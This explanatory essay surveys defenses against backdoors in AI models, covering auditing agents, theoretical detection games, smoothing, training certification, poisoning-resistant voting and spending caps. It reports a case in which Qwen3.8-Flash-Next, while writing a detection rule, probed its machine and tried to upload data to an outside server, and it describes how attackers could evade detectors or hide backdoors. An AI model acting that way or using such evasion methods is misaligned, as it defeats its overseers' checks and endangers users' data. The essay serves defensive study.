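Detection can be much more accurate when the detector knows more. Suppose the detector has the training data and knows both distributions, and no backdoored example could occur naturally. If the attacker replaces each of 1,000 examples with probability 1%, the best test fails only when the attacker happens to replace none of them. Its error rate is ½ × 0.99^1000, or about 0.002%.

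Practical detectors fall between these extremes. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the model has memorized a fixed trigger, and the Lazarus comparison relies on the attacker having made large changes to a few neurons. A narrower assumption makes it easier to detect backdoors that satisfy it, but also easier for an attacker to choose one that doesn't.

### More capable auditors

The best argument that scale helps is that AI agents should get better at inspecting models for backdoors as AI improves. A capable agent can study a particular model, form its own hypotheses about how someone might have tampered with it, and write a program to test each one, so it isn't tied to one fixed assumption.

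Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that agents built on the most capable models can identify anomalous weight edits. An agent also built a detector that flagged 91.4% of Lazarus models without needing a clean copy for comparison.

But the same abilities also help attackers. Zeng and colleagues say that Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.5, discovered the main idea behind Lazarus on its own in February 2026.

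The 91.4% figure is for one kind of attack. An attacker with access to the detector can also test a model before releasing it. If each new version of the edit had an independent 8.6% chance of passing, the attacker would need about 12 attempts on average and would have a 93% chance of at least one success in 30. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because they might all share the same detectable feature, or the attacker might learn from each failure and need fewer attempts. An attacker could also try to spread the edit over more neurons, with a smaller change to each.

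Once an attacker has published a model, its weights are fixed, and defenders can scan it again with every new generation of agents. The attacker therefore has to evade future auditors as well as present ones. This should make careless backdoors riskier to plant, but it doesn't help someone who relied on the model before a better auditor was available. Rescanning also wouldn't expose a cryptographically hidden backdoor unless a future auditor broke the underlying assumption.

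An auditor that is itself a large model would also have to be checked for backdoors, since it could have one that makes it approve any model containing a certain pattern. Using several auditors from different developers would reduce this risk, though they might share poisoned training data.

### The Qwen upload

A dispute in October 2026 showed how little one suspicious act by a model can settle. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said on October 26 that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing. *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) and *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (KIberblick, 2026) both relied on Cohere's account of the incident. Alibaba had not commented by October 27.

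Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) describes a test in which Cohere asked the model to write a rule for detecting malware downloads, as part of a benchmark for security analysts. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings and tried to send a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud address. Cohere's sandbox, an isolated test environment, blocked the connection.

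This looks like what a backdoored agent might do, but when Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a normal detection rule. Cohere estimated that the behavior occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000 and said it couldn't tell whether the cause was deliberate. According to Bot Mutiny, researchers who spoke to the news site TechCrunch thought a quirk of training was more likely.

Check Point, a security company that sells protection for AI agents, describes in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) how it replayed the moment of the attempted upload 64 times. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, reports that the destinations varied. This favors a training quirk over a backdoor, since someone who planted a backdoor to steal files would presumably want them sent to an address they control. It isn't conclusive, because the replays may reveal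 little about what led the model to that point.

The upload would be strong evidence of a backdoor only if it were much more likely with a backdoor than without one. Either a training quirk or a backdoor whose trigger rarely appears could produce one upload in more than 100,000 calls. Finding an input feature that reliably raises the rate would prove that the model has a trigger, but not that anyone planted it. Without such a feature, a tester would need at least 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior again. The sandbox blocked the upload and would have done so whatever the cause.

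## Guarantees that do not require searching for every trigger

Some defenses, like Cohere's sandbox, work whether or not the model has a trigger. It is hard to certify that a model has no backdoors because the certificate has to rule out any failure, on any input, of the exact model that a possibly dishonest trainer supplied, with only the model as evidence. Each approach below drops one of these requirements.

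### Judging each input as it arrives

A user needs correct answers only on the inputs that the model receives. A defender can therefore check whether each input is a trigger when it arrives. Christiano and colleagues study this defense as a game in which the attacker knows the defender's method and all models come from a known class F of functions that output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an honest model f from F.
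2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses a backdoored model f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A fair coin determines what the defender receives: either f with a random input from D, or f* with x*.
5. The defender can read the whole model and draw more inputs from D. They then accept or reject.

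The defender's confidence is their chance of giving the right verdict against the best attacker. Guessing gives ½.

The trigger has to be random so that the attacker must commit to f before knowing the trigger. Suppose each function in F outputs 1 on exactly one of N inputs. An attacker who controlled the trigger could pick x* at random, let f be the function that outputs 1 on x*, and let f* output 1 on some other random input. The defender would then see a random function from F and an unrelated random input whether or not the function was backdoored, so they could only guess.

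In the real game, the attacker fixes f first. Unless x* is the one input on which f outputs 1, f* must output 1 on x* to disagree with f. The defender can therefore reject whenever the model outputs 1 and be wrong with probability at most 1/N.

For other classes, the answer depends on the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of answers. It measures how flexible the class is. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence for a defender with unlimited computing time is

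1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε),

or ½ if that is larger. The symbol Θ hides a constant factor, but their proof gives limits for it. If the VC dimension is d, the best confidence lies between 1 − 15dε and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε. For d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, that is between 98.5% and 99.95%.

The defender achieves the 98.5% by relearning the model many times and taking a vote. In each round, they draw about 200,000 random inputs, label them with the suspect model, and use only these examples to predict the answer on the input being judged. On a random input, a known prediction method is wrong at most d/200,000 = 0.5% of the time. The backdoor can distort the examples only if they include an input on which f and f* disagree, and the probability of this is at most 200,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 20%. The defender repeats this a few thousand times with fresh examples and rejects the input if most predictions differ from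 the model's answer.

Distorted examples affect at most about a fifth of the votes, so they can't decide the result alone. The defender can still lose on inputs that are hard to predict even from good examples. With an average error of 0.5%, the method can fail in a quarter of the votes on up to 2% of triggers, and in half the votes on up to 1% of honest inputs. Averaging the 2% and the 1% gives the 1.5% chance of a wrong verdict, but an attacker who could choose the trigger would choose one from the 2%.

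No defender can do better than 99.95% in this example. The attacker takes 1,000 inputs that F can label in every possible way, gives 999 of them a probability of one in a million each, and gives the last one the remaining probability. About 0.1% of the time, the trigger is one of the 999. In those cases, the attacker flips the answer on that input alone, and the defender can only guess.

Even the 98.5% would have limited practical use. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, a service that answers a billion queries would reject ten million legitimate ones. The attacker in the game also gets only one trigger. Someone who could draw 100 triggers and test each against the defense might find two that it misses.

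Larger models make this defense harder because their VC dimension, d, is higher. Suppose d were eight billion, roughly the number of parameters in a small modern language model. To keep the 98.5%, ε could be at most one in eight trillion. A trigger of ten random letters would be rare enough. But the defender would need 1.6 trillion examples for each of several thousand votes, and the prediction method takes exponential time.

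Christiano and colleagues also describe a variant that samples a single model close to the suspect one and compares the two models' answers. They report no experiments, but suggest approximating this variant by randomly changing the suspect model's weights, which would avoid retraining from scratch.

### Defenders with limited computing time

If an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in F from examples, the defender can use it in place of the slow prediction method. Christiano and colleagues conclude that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, as long as ε is small enough.

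They also prove that the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable, assuming one-way functions and secure indistinguishability obfuscation. The attacker's backdoor-free model is an obfuscated program that uses a secret key to compute a random-looking bit for each input. The backdoored model contains a version of the key that doesn't work for the trigger x*, and has the opposite bit hard-coded for that input. Without the full key, no efficient defender can tell that this bit is wrong, so it wins with probability barely above ½. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because the two models differ on only one input out of 2ⁿ.

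Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a program, though they find it plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in a looser sense. They also note that a defender with the original key could easily detect the trigger, which is one reason to want records of how a model was made.

For decision trees, defending against a backdoor takes much less computation than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and gives the answer at the leaf the input reaches. If the inputs are uniformly random bits, a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them reach any given leaf k tests deep. The defender rejects any input that reaches an unusually deep leaf.

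In this example, the trees f and f* have at most 1,000 leaves each and may disagree on at most a share ε of random inputs, where ε is just under 10⁻¹⁰. Each leaf 17 or more questions deep receives less than one random input in 100,000, so fewer than 1% of random inputs reach any such leaf. If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth k in f and a leaf at depth k* in f*, the trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves, which is at least a share 2^−(k+k*) of all inputs. To keep this share below 10⁻¹⁰, k + k* must be at least 34. The trigger's leaf in f is almost always at most 16 deep, so its leaf in f* is at least 18 deep and the defender rejects the trigger. The check takes one run of the tree and needs no examples.

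Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense because it examines how the model reaches its answer. They hope for similar defenses for other kinds of model, but the simplest ideas don't carry over. Thomas Read found a logical formula and a backdoored version of it that disagree on exactly one input. At every gate of the backdoored formula, each possible combination of incoming values occurs on at least an eighth of random inputs, so a monitor that checked single gates for rare patterns would not detect the trigger.

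Another way to recognize triggers is to learn from examples of them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* proves that if a backdoor came only from poisoned labels, a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can learn the trigger rule by running the attacker's training procedure. The paper tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Attack success and the defender's reconstruction accuracy rose together when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn.

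This result is the closest to current language models among those on judging inputs. Scale need not make the method harder to apply, because the defender needs no more triggered examples than the attacker did. Those examples might come from the logs of an attack, but then the method doesn't protect the first victims.

### Cleaning the answers without finding the backdoor

A defender can still require every input to be safe, but stop relying on the supplied model's own answers and use the model only as a source of information for computing clean ones. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see. Two of them, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, also worked on the 2022 undetectability theorems.

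In an example similar to that of the bank, a tax authority buys a fraud classifier from a dishonest company. The company may have put its friends on a secret whitelist, or it may sell a service that gets any filing approved by changing "East 64th Street" to "E 64th St."

The aim is a procedure that gives practically the same answers whichever accurate model the company supplies, so that the company gains nothing by supplying a backdoored one. The authority has to assume something about how filings truly relate to fraud, but it need not assume anything about the model beyond its average accuracy, which it can check on a random sample of filings.

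Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of n input numbers, and the model is nearly right on all but a small share of inputs. To get a clean answer for an input x*, the defender picks two random points on a line through x*, each distributed like an ordinary input. They query the model at both points, fit a straight line to its answers and read off the value at x*. They repeat this with other lines and take the median, so a few corrupted answers don't matter. The defender never queries the model at x*, so a backdoor planted there has no effect.

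The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the defender needs no labeled examples, whereas learning the function from scratch would take labeled examples in proportion to n. However, the method magnifies the model's errors. An answer is guaranteed to be within δ of the truth only if the model is usually within δ/(20n), a margin 2,000 times smaller than δ for 100 inputs. The attacker can still control the answer within that margin of δ. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also give a version that uses some labeled examples, has slower error growth and removes any systematic bias, provided the noise in the true labels is not malicious.

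The same idea works for polynomials of degree d, using d + 1 points on each line, but the errors can grow by a factor of order (nd²)^d. For n = 100 inputs and degree d = 3, that factor is about 700 million. The team shows that growth of this general kind is unavoidable. Some polynomials are almost zero at nearly every point of a high-dimensional ball but equal 1 at its center, so a model can be very accurate on random inputs and still provide almost no information about the center.

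For functions of inputs that are each +1 or −1, the defender can build a whole clean model. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the inputs. The method assumes that the true function is close to one in which every nonzero weight has size at least τ. An accurate model must then have noticeable weight on the same parities, and the Goldreich-Levin algorithm can list them by querying the model. The defender discards the model's weights on these parities and estimates new ones from labeled examples. Since every accurate model leads to the same list, the attacker's choice of model has practically no effect on the result.

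This class includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. For trees about 10 questions deep on 1,000 inputs, cleaning takes polynomial time, which is faster than the best known general method of learning them from random examples. But τ is about 0.002 for these trees, and the guarantee holds only if the supplied model is wrong on at most (τ/12)² of inputs, or about one in 36 million.

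All these results assume that inputs are spread uniformly over a known set. Prompts are far from uniform, and nobody has a linear, polynomial or parity formula for good answers to them. The team also shows that when the true function has no structure, cleaning a model is no easier than learning from scratch. Larger models could help a little by being more accurate, and their size otherwise matters only through the computation each query takes. But people mostly use large models for tasks that have no simple formula, so this approach is a long way from working on those models.

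### Smoothing

In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues propose a defense for models whose output h(x) is a number between −1 and 1. The defender adds random noise to the input many times and averages the outputs. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each of the d input numbers. The averaged model h̃ satisfies

|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ 3.84 × ‖x − y‖ / σ,

so inputs that are close together get similar answers. This holds for any model, however malicious. The price is accuracy, because averaging can raise the mean error by up to

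2Lσ√d,

where L limits how fast the true answer changes with the input. The second bound assumes uniformly distributed inputs, but a user can also just test whether the averaged model is accurate enough.

For example, let d = 10,000, L = 0.001 and σ = 1. Averaging then adds at most 0.2 to the mean error, and changing the input by a length of 0.065 moves the output by at most 0.25. But the cosine backdoor from the same paper changes inputs by a length of more than 2. Limiting its effect to 0.25 would require a σ of about 31. The bound on the added error would then be over 6, which is uninformative because no error can exceed 2. A trainer who knows σ can always plant a backdoor that uses larger changes.

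Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out a different weakness of smoothing. An attacker can corrupt the model's answers on everything near one chosen input without noticeably lowering its average accuracy, so averaging the answers in that neighborhood also gives a wrong result. In the tax example, smoothing might stop the trick with the address, but it wouldn't remove the whitelist.

Goldwasser and colleagues say that similar theorems hold for bit strings, where the noise flips some of the bits. In language models, though, a trigger can be a whole sentence, and noise strong enough to destroy it would usually destroy the rest of the prompt too. The bounds don't depend on the number of parameters, but the loss of accuracy grows with input length.

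### Certifying how the model was made

If examining the weights can't show whether a model has a backdoor, the developer can offer other evidence. The claim that nobody planted a backdoor is about the model's history, so it depends on the training data, the program, the random numbers and the computation that turned them into weights.

A trainer can prove mathematically that they ran an agreed program on agreed data, but such a proof would not rule out the cosine backdoor unless it also covered the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies. The client can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that they drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one is honest.

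Generating the random numbers used in training honestly would also stop a trainer from planting the colliding inputs described by Bogdanov and colleagues, though collisions could still arise by chance. Certifying the training history can therefore support the claim that nobody knows a trigger, even when triggers exist.

The main obstacle for large models is the amount of work required. Goldwasser and colleagues say that proving the training correct takes considerably more work than the training itself. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes such proofs as generally unscalable for large language models. Its method instead proves that a model was trained on an approved data set but doesn't check how the training was done, so a trainer could presumably still tamper with the process. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers the shorter training that adapts an existing model, which leaves the original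 model's history unverified. *OVIG* (2026) and *Training Witnesses* (2026) continue the search for ways to verify training without trusting the trainer.

These proofs also assume that the client knows what the trainer should do. Goldwasser and colleagues consider it much harder to protect a client who is paying for expertise as well as computing power. If the trainer chooses the data and the program, proving that they ran that program on that data doesn't show that they chose either honestly.

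Even a perfect proof doesn't help if the agreed data already contain poison. A training set of 13.4 trillion tokens, the size used earlier for a model as large as DeepSeek-R1, would contain 13.4 billion documents if they averaged 1,000 tokens each. If 250 of those documents were poisoned, an auditor who read a million at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing even one. Automatic filters can check every document, but *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that data poisoning can survive defenses applied to the data.

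A developer can also limit the damage from a few poisoned examples by dividing the training data into, say, 20 parts, training a model on each part, and choosing each token by a vote among the models. Each poisoned example can affect only the model that trained on it. If a token wins by 15 votes to 5, four poisoned examples can't change the result, whatever they contain. This is a worst-case guarantee, but it covers only very small numbers of poisoned examples. If an attacker scattered 250 poisoned documents at random, every part would almost certainly contain some.

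*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) argues that such voting works better against practical attacks than the guarantee suggests. In one test with a 1-billion-parameter model and the data split into 20 parts, an attack that manipulated 10% of the preference data succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.49% of the time against the vote. That is far more poisoned data than a vote among 20 models can guarantee protection against, so the improvement was observed in this test but is not guaranteed. Using this method for a large model would mean training 20 models, each on a twentieth of the data, and running all of them for every answer.

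A larger model's training history is harder to certify because there is more data to audit and more computation to prove. Developers can already keep records of their own training runs, but someone who downloads a finished model has to trust those records. A clean history also doesn't establish the function claim, as the natural backdoors found by Tao and colleagues show.

### Limiting what one failure can cost

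An operator can also limit the damage from failures instead of requiring that none ever happen. This brings a high-stakes use closer to the low-stakes case, where average reliability is enough.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a purchasing agent, and each copy can spend $100 before someone reviews its orders. A trigger that reached every copy could cost $100,000 between reviews. If the company also capped total spending at $5,000, the loss couldn't exceed that, however well the trainer had hidden the backdoor.

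This is practical with current language models because ordinary software outside the model enforces the cap. The guarantee holds only if the agents cannot bypass the cap and the reviewer recognizes a bad order. If the reviewer is another copy of the same model, a trigger in the text of the order could affect it too.

A model's size doesn't change the calculation. But more capable models will probably be better at finding gaps in the restrictions, and their operators will be tempted to give them wider permissions. Some losses, such as the leak of a customer file, are irreversible. To prevent such a leak, the operator has to deny the model any access to the file, and then can't use the model for work that needs the file.
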